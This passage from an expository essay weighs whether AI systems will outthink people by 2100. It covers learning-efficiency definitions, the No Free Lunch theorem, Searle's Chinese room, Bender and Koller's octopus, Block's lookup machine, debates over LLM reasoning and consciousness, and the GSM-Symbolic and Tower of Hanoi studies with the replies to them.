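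A more serious problem is that the score counts only the actions a player takes during the game. Chollet's definition also counts everything a model learned in training, as priors or experience, and in 2019 he wrote that nobody should use such a test on systems with more built-in knowledge than it assumes. Astra has learned from far more text than anyone could read. ARC Prize did not say whether OpenAI had also trained it on games like these, which could have given it the kind of advantage Gemini may have had on the grid puzzles. Adult players bring decades of experience too, so the score leaves out prior learning on both sides. The result is good evidence that Astra can learn a small, unfamiliar game in fewer moves than most people, but it is not evidence that Astra needed less experience overall to gain that ability.

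### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues agree with Chollet that learning matters more than stored skill, but they reject his use of people as the standard. Yann LeCun, a winner of computing's Turing Award, wrote the paper with three others. The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity* reports his view that real intelligence shows when someone solves new problems without prior training.

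Goldfeder and colleagues argue that people are specialists who feel general because they cannot perceive their own blind spots. Evolution equipped humans for the tasks that kept their ancestors alive, so walking feels easy and chess feels hard, even though chess is easier than walking for computers. Magnus Carlsen may be the greatest human chess player ever, but writing a program that beats him is not difficult. They consider him good at chess only in comparison with other humans, who are bad at it.

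They then require that any definition of AGI be feasible, consistent and assessable. They reject Legg and Hutter's measure and Morris and colleagues' levels as infeasible because no machine with finite resources could perform well on so many tasks. They say the definitions by Chollet and by Hendrycks and colleagues are inconsistent because both call human abilities general. They also say OpenAI's definition is not assessable because testing it would require an ever-growing list of tasks.

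The consistency objection is mostly about the word "general". Hendrycks and colleagues could rename their AGI Score a "human-range score" without changing any of the tests. The claim about 2100 also doesn't depend on human intelligence being general, because a machine can be smarter than people even if human intelligence is specialized.

Their own goal is "superhuman adaptable intelligence", a system that can learn to outdo people at anything people can do and also learn useful tasks that people cannot do. They measure it by how quickly the system learns new skills. Their definition covers at least as many tasks as the definitions they reject, but it does not require the system to have every skill at once. They do not specify what makes a task useful.

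Learning speed is also a different measure from Chollet's. Suppose the learner who needs 100 chess games plays one an hour, and the learner who needs a million plays 50,000 an hour. The first takes 100 hours and the second takes 20. Chollet would call the first more intelligent, but a test of learning time would favour the second.

### The No Free Lunch theorem

Goldfeder and colleagues base much of their case on the No Free Lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. Roughly, according to the theorem, no method of learning or searching does better than any other when averaged over all possible problems.

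Suppose a lamp has been on for ten nights, and you have to predict whether it will be on for the eleventh. There are 2,048 possible patterns of on and off over eleven nights, and only two of them begin with ten nights on. One ends with the lamp on and the other with it off. If every pattern is equally likely, either prediction has a 50% chance of being right, so the first ten nights don't help you predict the eleventh.

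In a real house, the first prediction is much better, because lamps and the people who use them behave in regular ways. The theorem gives equal weight to worlds where the past is no guide to the future, and these vastly outnumber the orderly ones. It shows that a learner must make assumptions, which is the lesson Chollet draws from it. One learner could still be better than another at every problem people actually face. The theorem doesn't rule out Legg and Hutter's measure either, because their formula gives some problems more weight than others.

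Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that if a system divides a fixed amount of energy among more and more tasks, the share for each one approaches zero, so a specialist should perform better. But this assumes that every task needs its own share. Learning arithmetic helps with accounting, physics and baking, and a system has to learn it only once. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that related tasks can help one another, but point out that training on several tasks can also make a system worse at some of them. They cite AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, as an example of what specialisation achieves.

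AlphaFold shows that specialising can improve performance, but not that broad ability is impossible. Goldfeder and colleagues note that some broad language models send each request to specialised parts of the network. If so, a system with specialised parts can still have broad abilities. A hospital can treat both broken legs and heart attacks even if no single doctor is good at both. A machine built this way could outperform people at nearly everything by 2100.

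### Whether people can learn anything

LeCun had already made the argument about blind spots on a podcast in December 2025, where he said there is "no such thing as general intelligence". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, and Elon Musk agreed with Hassabis.

The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* quotes Hassabis's reply. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent, but argued that the brain is roughly a Turing machine, an idealised computer that can carry out any calculation any computer can. Given enough time, memory and data, he said, such a system can learn anything computable. He also thought LeCun had drawn the wrong lesson from chess. Carlsen may not play perfectly, but Hassabis found it amazing that brains evolved for hunting and gathering could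 invent chess at all, let alone science and the Boeing 747.

Goldfeder and colleagues answer that, even if the brain is roughly a Turing machine, people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

They are right that ability in principle proves little. A cheap laptop with unlimited memory and time could also run any program, and nobody would call it intelligent for that reason. But the tiny fraction matters little too, because most possible problems are like memorising a trillion random digits, which nobody has any reason to do. Hassabis's point about invention is stronger because it concerns what people have done. People who are bad at chess built machines that are superb at it, so people can achieve more with tools than with their brains alone.

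### Learning as a test of the claim about 2100

If intelligence is the ability to learn, the claim becomes that by 2100 an AI system will need less experience than humans to master almost any new task people care about. Astra arguably already needs less experience than ordinary members of the public to master small games. The claim is still open for the best human learners and for most of the things people learn.

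An independent panel could test this by inventing tasks after the developers have finished training the system. The panel might devise a board game, a language with its own grammar and a simulated factory with unfamiliar machines. People and the system would get the same lessons, and the panel would count how many each needed to reach a pass mark. If good language students needed 40 lessons and the system needed 15, the system would win that round. The panel would use each task only once, because published tasks soon become training data. It would also have to decide in advance whether to count the system's earlier training, which Chollet's definition includes but ARC-AGI-3 leaves out.

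Some of the tasks should take weeks, and the panel should return to them later. An ARC-AGI-3 game takes minutes, so a model could score 99.9% and remember nothing about it the next day. This is a real possibility, since GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage. Someone who learns a trade in March is usually better at it by June, and a machine that had to start again every morning would not have learned the trade in the same sense.

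A machine could also fail this test and still outperform everyone. A chess program that needed a million games to learn would be a poor learner by Chollet's standard, even if it played them all overnight and was the best player in the world the next morning.

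## The objection that machines do not really think

Tests of conversation, range and learning speed all measure a machine's results. Many people would accept every result and still deny that the machine was thinking, because they object to how it gets its answers. This objection has three forms, which people often confuse. The objection about meaning is that the machine handles words without grasping what they stand for. The objection about procedure is that whatever happens between the question and the answer is not reasoning. The objection about consciousness is that thinking requires experience and machines have none.

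A reply to one of these objections may not answer the others. For example, a robot that could see the milk it talked about might know what "milk" means and still feel nothing.

### The Chinese room

The best-known argument about meaning comes from the philosopher John Searle. His paper *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) responded to programs from Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned and storms out without paying. Such a program could answer "no" when asked whether he ate the hamburger, although the story never says so. Some researchers concluded that the program literally understood the story. Searle called this view "strong AI". He did not object to "weak AI", which treats programs as useful tools for studying the mind.

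Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room. People outside pass him batches of Chinese writing, with rules in English for matching the symbols by shape and handing other symbols back. He doesn't know that the batches contain background information, a story and some questions, or that the symbols he hands back are answers. Eventually the rules become so good, and he becomes so quick, that his answers are "absolutely indistinguishable" from a native speaker's. He answers questions about English stories just as well, but those are the only stories he understands.

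The argument runs as follows:

1. A computer running a program only handles symbols by their shape, as the man does.
2. The man can do this, and give perfect answers, without understanding Chinese.
3. So running a program is never enough by itself for understanding.

Searle calls the missing property "intentionality", which means being about something. To the man in the Chinese room, the English word "hamburger" is about hamburgers, but its Chinese equivalent is just a squiggle.

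Searle denied that a machine could think solely because it runs the right software, but he did not rule out a thinking machine by 2100. He answered the question "Could a machine think?" with "obviously, yes", because people are machines of that kind. He believed that brains produce understanding through their physical and chemical properties, and that an artificial device with the same causal powers would understand too, perhaps using different chemistry.

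The most popular response, the systems reply, is that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the scratch paper and the stored symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese even though he does not. Searle answered that the man could memorise everything and work outdoors. The entire system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Searle argued that the only evidence that a subsystem in the man's head understands Chinese would be that the answers are good, and whether good answers are enough is the point in dispute. He added that a stomach can also be described as processing information, though nobody thinks it understands anything.

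The memorising step proves less than Searle thought. A Windows laptop cannot run a Mac program directly, but it can run software that imitates a Mac, and the imitation Mac can run the program. In the same way, the man might carry out, entirely in his head, a process that understands Chinese even though he understands none himself. His ignorance of Chinese therefore leaves open whether the process understands it.

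The robot reply is that the computer needs a body, because a camera and limbs would connect its symbols to the things they stand for. Searle pointed out that people who make this reply already concede that handling symbols is not enough. He then imagined himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives come from the camera, and some of those he sends out move the limbs, but nobody has told him so, and he is still only matching shapes.

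Here the two replies are stronger together. The man in the robot may not know that a certain symbol appears whenever a hamburger is in front of the camera, but on some theories of meaning that reliable connection is part of what makes the symbol refer to hamburgers. Searle considered a combined version, in which a robot behaves just like a person and its computer copies every connection in a human brain. He agreed that we would be unable to resist crediting this robot with a mind until we learned that a formal program explained its behaviour.

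Searle's answer to simulated brains depends heavily on his view of biology. He replaced the computer with a man opening and closing water pipes, one for each connection in a Chinese speaker's brain, and said that neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese. He argued that the pipes would copy the pattern of the brain's activity but not its causal powers. Which materials have those powers was, he said, an empirical question. But his argument rules out using good answers as the test, and he did not offer another one.

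### The octopus and the stochastic parrot

Searle's man follows rules that somebody wrote for him, whereas a language model learns patterns from text. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), adapted the objection to language models. They define meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression, such as "Open the window!", and i is what the speaker intends to communicate. Understanding an expression means working out i from e. Speakers' intentions concern windows, people and other things outside language, but a collection of text contains only the expressions.

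They illustrate this with two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

The octopus handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus doesn't know what coconuts or ropes are, but it can reply "Cool idea, great job!" because B used to reply that way to similar messages. Then a bear attacks A, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus cannot help, because it has never connected the words "bear" and "stick" with actual bears or sticks.

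As premises and a conclusion, the argument is:

1. Meaning connects words with things outside language.
2. A system that learns only by predicting text has access only to the words.
3. Nobody can work out the connection from the words alone.
4. So such a system does not learn meaning.

Searle assumed that his room would give perfect answers, but Bender and Koller expect the octopus to fail "a sufficiently sensitive test". When they gave the bear problem to GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, it produced the reply "You're not going to get away with this!"

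In 2021 Bender and three co-authors called language models "stochastic parrots", which became the slogan for this view. Stochastic means governed by chance, and the phrase suggests that a model strings words together by probability, without understanding them. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, note that people sometimes take the label to mean that models have no internal structure or abilities. Its original point was that learning from text does not give a model the relation to the world and to other speakers that people have when they use language.

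The second premise no longer describes the leading systems. Bender and Koller applied their argument only to systems trained solely to predict strings of text. They accepted that a system could learn some meaning from pictures, or from data that specifies how pieces of text are related. They also argued that a model that saw only programs could not learn what the programs do when they run. But they conceded that code often comes with tests that pair inputs with correct outputs, and that a learner equipped to recognise these tests would have a partial link to what the code means. Today's developers go much further and train models on images, people's ratings and problems with checkable answers. The resulting models can complete long programming tasks, which would be hard to do without tracking what code does.

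The third premise depends on a theory of meaning. Freire and colleagues explain that the parrot argument works only if meaning depends on a link to something outside the speaker. But in distributional semantics, a word's meaning is its pattern of relations to other words. Conceptual role semantics instead bases meaning on the inferences a concept supports, such as from "it is a dog" to "it is an animal". A language model could have some grasp of meaning on either theory, though Freire and colleagues doubt that conceptual role semantics fits how models work. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace the dispute to deep disagreements about what language and cognition are, which explains why better models have not ended it.

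### Block's machine that looks up every reply

Someone who grants that a machine's words have meaning can still object to how it chooses them. The classic example is in the philosopher Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Only a finite number of conversations can be typed in an hour, and Block imagined programmers listing every one in which one side's remarks are all sensible, perhaps by writing whatever his Aunt Bertha would say. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. When the interrogator replies, it searches for conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on.

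1. The machine would reply sensibly to anything that anyone could type in an hour.
2. It has "the intelligence of a toaster", because it only looks up what its programmers wrote.
3. So sensible replies are not enough for intelligence, and it matters how a system produces them.

Block used "intelligence" to mean having thought or reason at all, rather than being smarter than someone else. He also gave the more everyday example of Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once and looks like a genius until you find out that he is copying each one's moves against the other.

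Block's view allows a machine to be intelligent without working as people do. He thought it would be chauvinism to call friendly Martians unintelligent if they turned out to process information very differently from us. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (2025) describes a similar assumption, the "cognition thesis", that cognition can arise in systems with very different structures. Scientists who look for cognition in octopuses, bees and even slime moulds already rely on something like this. Block's conclusion excludes only certain processes, most clearly looking up prepared replies.

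Nobody could build Block's machine. He makes the rough assumption that there are 10^15 meaningful 20-word sentences and that an hour's conversation contains about 100 sentences. That gives (10^15)^100, or 10^1500, possible conversations, while the observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms. A smaller version stores just one reply to each thing the interrogator might say. If the interrogator types 50 of the 100 sentences, this version still needs about (10^15)^50, or 10^750, replies. Even at one atom per reply, the universe has enough atoms for the fifth question (10^75 replies) but not for the sixth (10^90).

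Block answered that his argument requires only that the machine be logically possible. That is a good answer to someone who defines intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly, because one imaginary counterexample can refute a definition. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a published reply, disputes even this and argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal process, reveals its lack of intelligence.

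But the size matters to anyone who thinks real chatbots work like Block's machine. On his figures, there are about 2,500 possible opening sentences for every adjustable number in LLaMa-3.1-405B, so the model could not store a separate reply even to each first remark. It has to compute replies to new remarks, using something much more compact than a list. The AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon thought the task of intelligence was to avoid this kind of explosive search. Block replied that anyone who adds this condition to the definition of intelligence has conceded his point, because it is a condition on the process that produces the replies. He was right, but language models appear to meet the condition.

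### Whether language models reason

Recent versions of the procedural objection deal with what language models actually compute. Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, surveys definitions of reasoning and finds that most amount to thinking about something logically and systematically in order to reach a conclusion. The argument is then:

1. Reasoning is logical and systematic thinking.
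2. A language model produces likely continuations of text, and nothing in its design or training forces these to be logically consistent.
3. So a language model does not reason, and "inference", in the statistician's sense of prediction from data, is a better word for what it does.

Højer supports the second premise by describing a language model as a Markov chain, a process in which the probabilities for the next step depend only on the present state. For a language model, the state is the text it can currently take in. The description is accurate but proves little, because it also fits a program that checks mathematical proofs. That program's next step depends only on the current contents of the computer's memory, yet its steps are logical.

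Højer's proposed measurements are more useful. Suppose we tell a model that every shop with its lights on is open and that Ada's shop has its lights on, then ask whether Ada's shop is open. The model gives "yes" a probability of 95% and "no" 5%. When we replace "Ada" with "Ben", it gives 80% and 20%. The logic is the same, so the probabilities should be too. The first measure is the distance between the two sets of probabilities, calculated as half the sum of the absolute differences, or (0.15 + 0.15)/2 = 0.15. A perfectly logical system would score zero. The second measure is how far the probability of a valid conclusion falls short of 100%, which is 5 percentage points for Ada and 20 for Ben. These measures turn a dispute about a word into a question of degree, and researchers could apply similar ones to people, whose judgements also shift with the wording of a problem.

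Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, concentrate on inference to the best explanation, which Chen and colleagues used to argue that AI has reached human level. It runs from a wet lawn back to rain as the likely cause, whereas deduction runs from rain to a wet lawn, and induction from many wet lawns to a general rule. The argument of Floridi and colleagues is roughly this:

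1. Inferring the best explanation means producing possible explanations, comparing them and checking them against the world.
2. A language model produces the words that probably come next and has no check on whether they are true.
3. So it only appears to infer the best explanation.

If someone asks why a car won't start on a cold morning, a model may mention a weak battery and thick oil, then settle on the battery. According to Floridi and colleagues, it does so because explanations in its training text tend to follow that pattern. They also observe that models offer an explanation even when none is justified, whereas a careful person would ask for more information. They think the hidden steps of a reasoning model make no difference, because those steps are also predicted tokens.

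A model can run a search or a calculation to check its answer. They anticipate this reply and say that needing such additions only proves their point. But a doctor who orders a blood test also depends on something outside her head to find out whether her explanation is true, and choosing the right test is part of her reasoning.

### Three defences of machine reasoning

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed the "intentional stance", in which, as Freire and colleagues describe it, we treat a system as if it had beliefs and goals whenever that is the best way to predict what it will do. For example, it is much easier to predict a chess program by supposing that it "wants" to protect its queen than by following its electronics. Freire and colleagues take the stance to be purely practical, implying nothing about what the program is really like. On that reading, it explains why people describe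 chatbots in mental terms but does not answer Searle's objection. Dennett went further, holding that being reliably predictable in this way is all there is to having beliefs. That would answer the objection, but Searle thought that attributing beliefs to thermostats was absurd enough to refute any theory that did so.

The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever make the bolder claim, in *Going Whole Hog* (2025), that systems like ChatGPT have understanding, beliefs, desires, knowledge and intentions. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) quotes their description of ChatGPT as "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent". Cappelen and Dever start from ordinary observations, such as that ChatGPT answers questions, and infer one mental ability from another. They argue that answering a question implies knowing something, that knowing something implies believing it,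 and so on for the rest of the set.

Cappelen and Dever have two general replies to critics. The first is that it is a fallacy to argue that a system cannot think because it is "just" a next-token predictor. This works as well against Floridi and colleagues as against Vannacci, because "it predicts tokens" and "it compares explanations" could both be true of the same system. The second reply is to what they call "Games of Lacks", in which a critic names something that models lack, such as a body, and declares it necessary for thought. Cappelen and Dever answer that models do not lack it or that thought does not require it, often by pointing to the variety among humans. Someone blind from birth has never seen red, for example, but can still know that ripe tomatoes are red.

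The first step is the weak point. A talking clock tells you the time when you press a button, but few people would say it knows the time. Cappelen and Dever need ChatGPT to give answers in a stronger sense than this, which a follower of Searle will not grant. Cappelen and Dever do point out that the impression of talking to someone soon fades with ELIZA, a simple 1960s chatbot, but survives long exchanges with a modern model. Freire and colleagues reply that accuracy can decline in long conversations, and that better performance might only make the illusion stronger.

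Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, defend the more modest position that imitating the process of thinking a problem through can itself be a form of reasoning, and that reasoning can be "purely behavioral". They accept that models lack human understanding and that "stochastic parrot" was a fair description of early ones. But they argue that the description doesn't fit reasoning models, which can correct their own mistakes and get new information from the text they generate.

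Kempt and Lavie compare this with how people learn. Children often copy a method before they grasp the principle behind it, and many adults can do long division without being able to explain why it works. They admit that simulated reasoning is brittle and prone to errors of common sense. They suggest asking whether machine reasoning is at human level instead of whether it is human-like, and warn that calling models parrots may lead the public to underestimate what they can do.

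Some simulations of a process are also real instances of it. A computer that simulates addition produces a real sum, although one that simulates a rainstorm makes nothing wet. The dispute is over whether reasoning is more like addition or more like rain. For working out a proof, addition is the better comparison, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on who or what produced it.

But Kempt and Lavie's account isn't quite as behavioural as they suggest. They define reasoning as solving problems or producing new information "by virtue of one's own intellectual capacity", and the word "own" excludes Block's machine, whose capacity belongs to its programmers. So even to apply their definition, we have to know something about where the answers come from.

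### What counts as reasoning

Much of the disagreement comes from different definitions of reasoning. Three common ones give different verdicts on the same systems.

| Reasoning is … | Block's machine | A reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Following rules of inference | No, it only looks things up | Partly: its steps often obey the rules, but nothing guarantees it |
| Responding to reasons | No | Undecided until we know what drives its answers |
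| Any process that reliably reaches justified conclusions | Yes, if its programmers wrote well-justified replies | Yes, in subjects where it is reliable |

A rule of inference is a pattern such as "if P then Q; P; therefore Q". A theorem-proving program from the 1960s follows such rules perfectly, so by this definition it reasons better than most people. By the same definition, a nurse who correctly senses that a patient is about to get worse may not be reasoning at all. One survey that Højer cites avoids this result by also recognising "informal reasoning", which relies on intuition, experience and common sense. Højer's case against language models is based on logic and mostly does not address informal reasoning.

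Responding to reasons means reaching a conclusion because of the facts that support it. If a model concludes that a shop is shut because it is Sunday, changing the day to Monday should change its answer, but changing the colour of the door should not. A model might write a sensible list of steps that played no part in producing its answer, and it would then fail by this definition even with a perfect score. Checking whether the steps played a part requires experiments on the model itself. Some philosophers would add that the model must grasp the reason as a reason, which brings back the dispute about meaning.

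The reliability definition is the broadest. It includes a child who does long division by rote, a reasoning model that dependably produces correct proofs, and Block's machine. Many people will take the inclusion of Block's machine as a sign that the definition leaves something out. But reliability is usually what matters to someone who has to decide whether to trust an answer.

### Consciousness

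Cappelen and Dever deliberately leave consciousness out of their case, and for some critics that omits the main thing. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, whom Turing answered in 1950, wanted a machine to write a sonnet because of emotions it had felt. The argument has this form:

1. Thinking requires conscious experience.
2. Machines of the kind in question have no conscious experience.
3. So they do not think.

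The first premise is doubtful as a claim about thinking in general. People sometimes give up on a crossword clue and have the answer come to them an hour later, so they seem to have done some of the work unconsciously. One can reserve the word "thinking" for the conscious part, but then the conclusion depends partly on how the word is defined.

The second premise depends on what produces consciousness, and there is no accepted theory. Functionalists hold that the right organisation is enough, whatever the material. Freire and colleagues report that the philosopher David Chalmers takes the possibility of machine consciousness seriously but sees important obstacles in current language models. They lack the feedback loops found in brains, a central "workspace" that shares information among parts, and unified agency. Future systems might have all three. Searle and others tie consciousness to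 biology. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, for instance, argues that copying the functions associated with consciousness would not by itself show that experience was present.

What a model says about itself is poor evidence either way, because its training text is full of people describing their feelings. Expert opinion is the best guide available, though a weak one. Freire and colleagues cite a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, conducted before ChatGPT, in which about 3% accepted or leaned towards the view that AI systems of the time were conscious, while 82% rejected it or leaned against it. In a later survey, AI researchers' median estimate of the chance that some AI systems have subjective experience was 1% for 2024, 25% for 2034 and 70% for 2100. Most of those researchers therefore thought the second premise would probably be false of some machines by 2100.

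### What follows if the machine answers perfectly

These arguments, as Searle, Block and Jefferson's followers state them, give no reason to expect worse answers from a machine. Searle assumes that the answers from the room are as good as a native speaker's. Block's machine is designed to reply sensibly to whatever the interrogator types. The argument from consciousness is not about the quality of answers.

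Suppose that in 2100 a program diagnoses rare diseases better than any team of doctors. Even if Searle is right that it does not know what "fever" means, and even if it has no feelings, patients would still be wise to consult it. All three forms of the process objection therefore apply only to the claim that AI will think, not to the claim that it will outperform people.

The one exception is when people use "smarter" to mean "understands more". If Searle is right, a computer has no understanding, so no program could be smarter than a child in that sense, however many diseases it diagnosed. A forecaster who means this should say so, because no behavioural test could show that the forecast had come true.

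### The prediction that would make the objection matter

The objection bears on performance only with an extra premise, that a system with the wrong process will fail when it meets something new. Bender and Koller's story of the bear includes such a premise, and Floridi and colleagues say that a model may fail on a slightly altered problem that people could adapt to. Shao and Cheng (2025) state the premise most clearly in *CoT is Not True Reasoning, It Is Just a Tight Constraint*, where CoT stands for chain of thought. They argue that asking a model for intermediate steps makes it imitate the form of reasoning in its training text. They expect it to do well on variations of familiar problems and badly on problems with a different structure.

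A testable version has to say what counts as new and whom the machine is compared with. Take a principle that the system already applies correctly, such as carrying digits in addition. Collect familiar problems that use it. Then write new problems that need the same principle but whose symbols, wording or setting resemble nothing in the training data. Give both sets to the machine and to people who know the principle, with the same tools. The prediction is:

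(machine's score on familiar problems − its score on new ones) is much greater than (people's score on familiar problems − their score on new ones)

The objection should also include the claim that further training of the same kind will not close the gap on the next set of new problems. Otherwise, it would apply only to this year's models and have no bearing on 2100.

Three invented results show what the prediction can and cannot establish.

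| Result | Machine: familiar | Machine: new | People: familiar | People: new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 40% | 85% | 80% |
| B | 98% | 85% | 70% | 65% |
| C | 95% | 91% | 85% | 80% |

In result A, the machine's score drops 55 points and people's drops 5, so the critics' prediction is correct, and people do better on the new problems. In result C, the machine's score drops 4 points and people's drops 5, so the prediction is wrong. In result B, the machine's score drops 13 points and people's drops 5, which suggests that the machine relies more on familiarity, but it still beats people by 20 points on the new problems. Anyone who uses the process objection against the claim about 2100 has to predict that the machine's score will drop below people's on tasks that matter.

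Critics must also accept in advance that some successes would count against them. Floridi and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may have done well on Raven's matrices because its training data included descriptions of such problems. That suspicion is reasonable for a published test, but if critics raise it after every success, no result could prove them wrong. Success on open problems in mathematics is harder to explain this way, because no training text contained the solutions that AI systems found in 2026.

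Shao and Cheng give an example that is easier to check. They expect a model that adds three-digit numbers correctly to fail if the problem uses a radically different system of symbols, because they think it cannot work out the rules for itself. Anyone could invent such a system in an afternoon, keep it off the internet, and give the same short explanation to a model and a class of students.

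## Evidence on how AI systems reach their answers

How an AI system reasons matters for the claim about 2100 only if a wrong process makes it fail on new problems that people can solve. Researchers have looked for such failures by altering familiar problems, tracing calculations inside a model, and comparing models' answers with people's. Much of the detailed work is on models from 2024 and 2025, so it is a better guide to which kinds of failure to look for than to how often today's models fail.

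### School arithmetic with the numbers changed

GSM8K, a benchmark of more than 8,000 school arithmetic problems, was for years a standard test of reasoning in language models. By 2024 many models did well on it, but the questions were public and might have been in their training data. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 of the questions into templates, generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers, and tested 25 models on them.

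Suppose that in the original problem, Maya sells 12 loaves on Monday, 15 on Tuesday and twice Monday's number on Wednesday, for a total of 12 + 15 + 24 = 51. In a new version, Omar sells 13 on Monday, 20 on Tuesday and twice Monday's number on Wednesday, for a total of 13 + 20 + 26 = 59. Anyone who solved the first problem by reasoning should be able to solve the second.

Many of the models scored inconsistently on rewritten versions of the same problems. Changing the numbers lowered their scores more than changing the names did. Google's Gemma2-9B scored over 12 points higher on its best set of 100 problems than on its worst, although both sets needed the same steps. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original questions was near the top of the range of scores on the rewritten ones, as one would expect if some of the originals had leaked into the training data.

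Mirzadeh and colleagues also added a remark that looked relevant but did not affect the answer, such as "three of Tuesday's loaves had seeds on top". A solver who subtracts the three gets 48 instead of 51. Scores fell by up to 65%, and models still struggled when the prompt included several worked solutions to the same question. Mirzadeh and colleagues suspected that the models were copying steps from similar problems in their training data rather than reasoning logically.

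The results with changed numbers only weakly support this. GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama3-8b lost almost no accuracy when the names and numbers changed. All 25 models predict tokens, so token prediction alone cannot explain why some of the others lost more, but leaked questions could. The irrelevant remark is better evidence because it lowered the accuracy of all the leading models of the time. But pupils also learn to expect every number in a school problem to matter, and some might make the same mistake. The study tested no people, so it cannot show that the models were easier to mislead than people.

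### The Tower of Hanoi

A team at Apple that included several of the same researchers moved on to puzzles whose difficulty they could control. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) gives one reason for distrusting exams. The team tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two DeepSeek models on AIME, an American school mathematics competition. People did better on the 2025 exam than on the 2024 exam, which suggests that the 2025 exam was easier. The models did worse on it, perhaps because the 2024 questions had been online for longer.

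Their best-known puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi. It has three pegs, and a stack of disks on the left peg with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the whole stack to the right peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With three disks, the shortest solution has seven moves:

1. Move the small disk to the right peg.
2. Move the medium disk to the middle peg.
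3. Move the small disk onto the medium one.
4. Move the large disk to the right peg.
5. Move the small disk to the left peg.
6. Move the medium disk onto the large one.
7. Move the small disk onto the medium one.

The first three moves get the smaller disks out of the large disk's way, and the last three put them back on top of it. The same plan works for any number of disks. To move eight, the player moves seven out of the way, moves the largest, and moves the seven back on top. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so N disks need at least 2^N − 1 moves.

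The models had to write out every move, and a simulator checked them in order.

| Disks | Fewest moves | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost always right |
| 8 | 255 | The first wrong move typically came at around move 40 |
| 10 | 1,023 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet went wrong at around move 100 |
| 12 | 4,095 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet went wrong before move 50 |

The models' accuracy began to fall sharply at seven or eight disks, and beyond some point each model got almost nothing right. The models wrote longer chains of thought as the puzzles got harder, but near that point they began writing shorter ones, even though they were well below their length limit. Giving the models the method in the prompt, so that they only had to carry it out, did not help.

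The shortest solution to the puzzle with 12 disks starts with the same 1,023 moves as the solution with 10, because the player must first move the ten smallest disks out of the way. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves when the puzzle had 10 disks, but fewer than 50 when it had 12. The first 50 moves would be equally easy in both cases for a person or program following the method, so Claude was probably not carrying out one fixed procedure.

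Random errors in choosing tokens do not explain the collapse either, although a long list of moves gives them many chances to occur. With randomness on, DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles. When Shojaee and colleagues turned it off, the model solved none.

In another puzzle, actors and their agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be near someone else's agent unless their own is there too. The version with three pairs takes only 11 moves, yet Claude made only about four valid moves before going wrong. Shojaee and colleagues think that large versions of this puzzle are rare on the web, so the models may have encountered few of them in training. That fits the idea that models depend on familiarity, though choosing who should cross is also harder than following the Hanoi routine.

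### The replies to Apple

In the best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) says that Anthropic's Claude Opus did most of the writing. The reply makes three main criticisms, some stronger than others.

The clearest flaw was in the river puzzle, which has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three. Shojaee and colleagues at Apple had marked models wrong for failing to solve these cases. They dropped them in a revised version of the paper, but pointed out that most of the models had already failed with three pairs, which is solvable.

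Lawsen also blamed limits on the length of a model's output. A move takes about 10 tokens to write, so a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 or perhaps 13 disks. But many models collapsed at eight disks, which take 255 moves and only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen accepted this and suggested that the models chose to stop early, quoting one that broke off to avoid making its answer too long. Stopping early could explain an unfinished list of moves, but not an illegal move at around move 40.

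The third criticism is that typing out moves is a poor test of reasoning. Lawsen asked several models for a short program to print the solution for 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. The models did this very accurately, using fewer than 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials for firm statistics. Shojaee and colleagues answered that programs for this puzzle are probably in the training data, and that a teacher who asks students to do calculus by hand in an exam already knows that software can solve the problems.

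Both sides have a point, because they are testing different things. Apple tested whether models can follow a procedure reliably without help, and in early 2025 they often could not. But for the claim that AI will outperform people, a machine that writes a correct program has solved the puzzle. Apple did not test people, and many of them would probably lose their place while writing out 1,023 moves by hand. However, a person who understood the method would know what had gone wrong and could start again from there.

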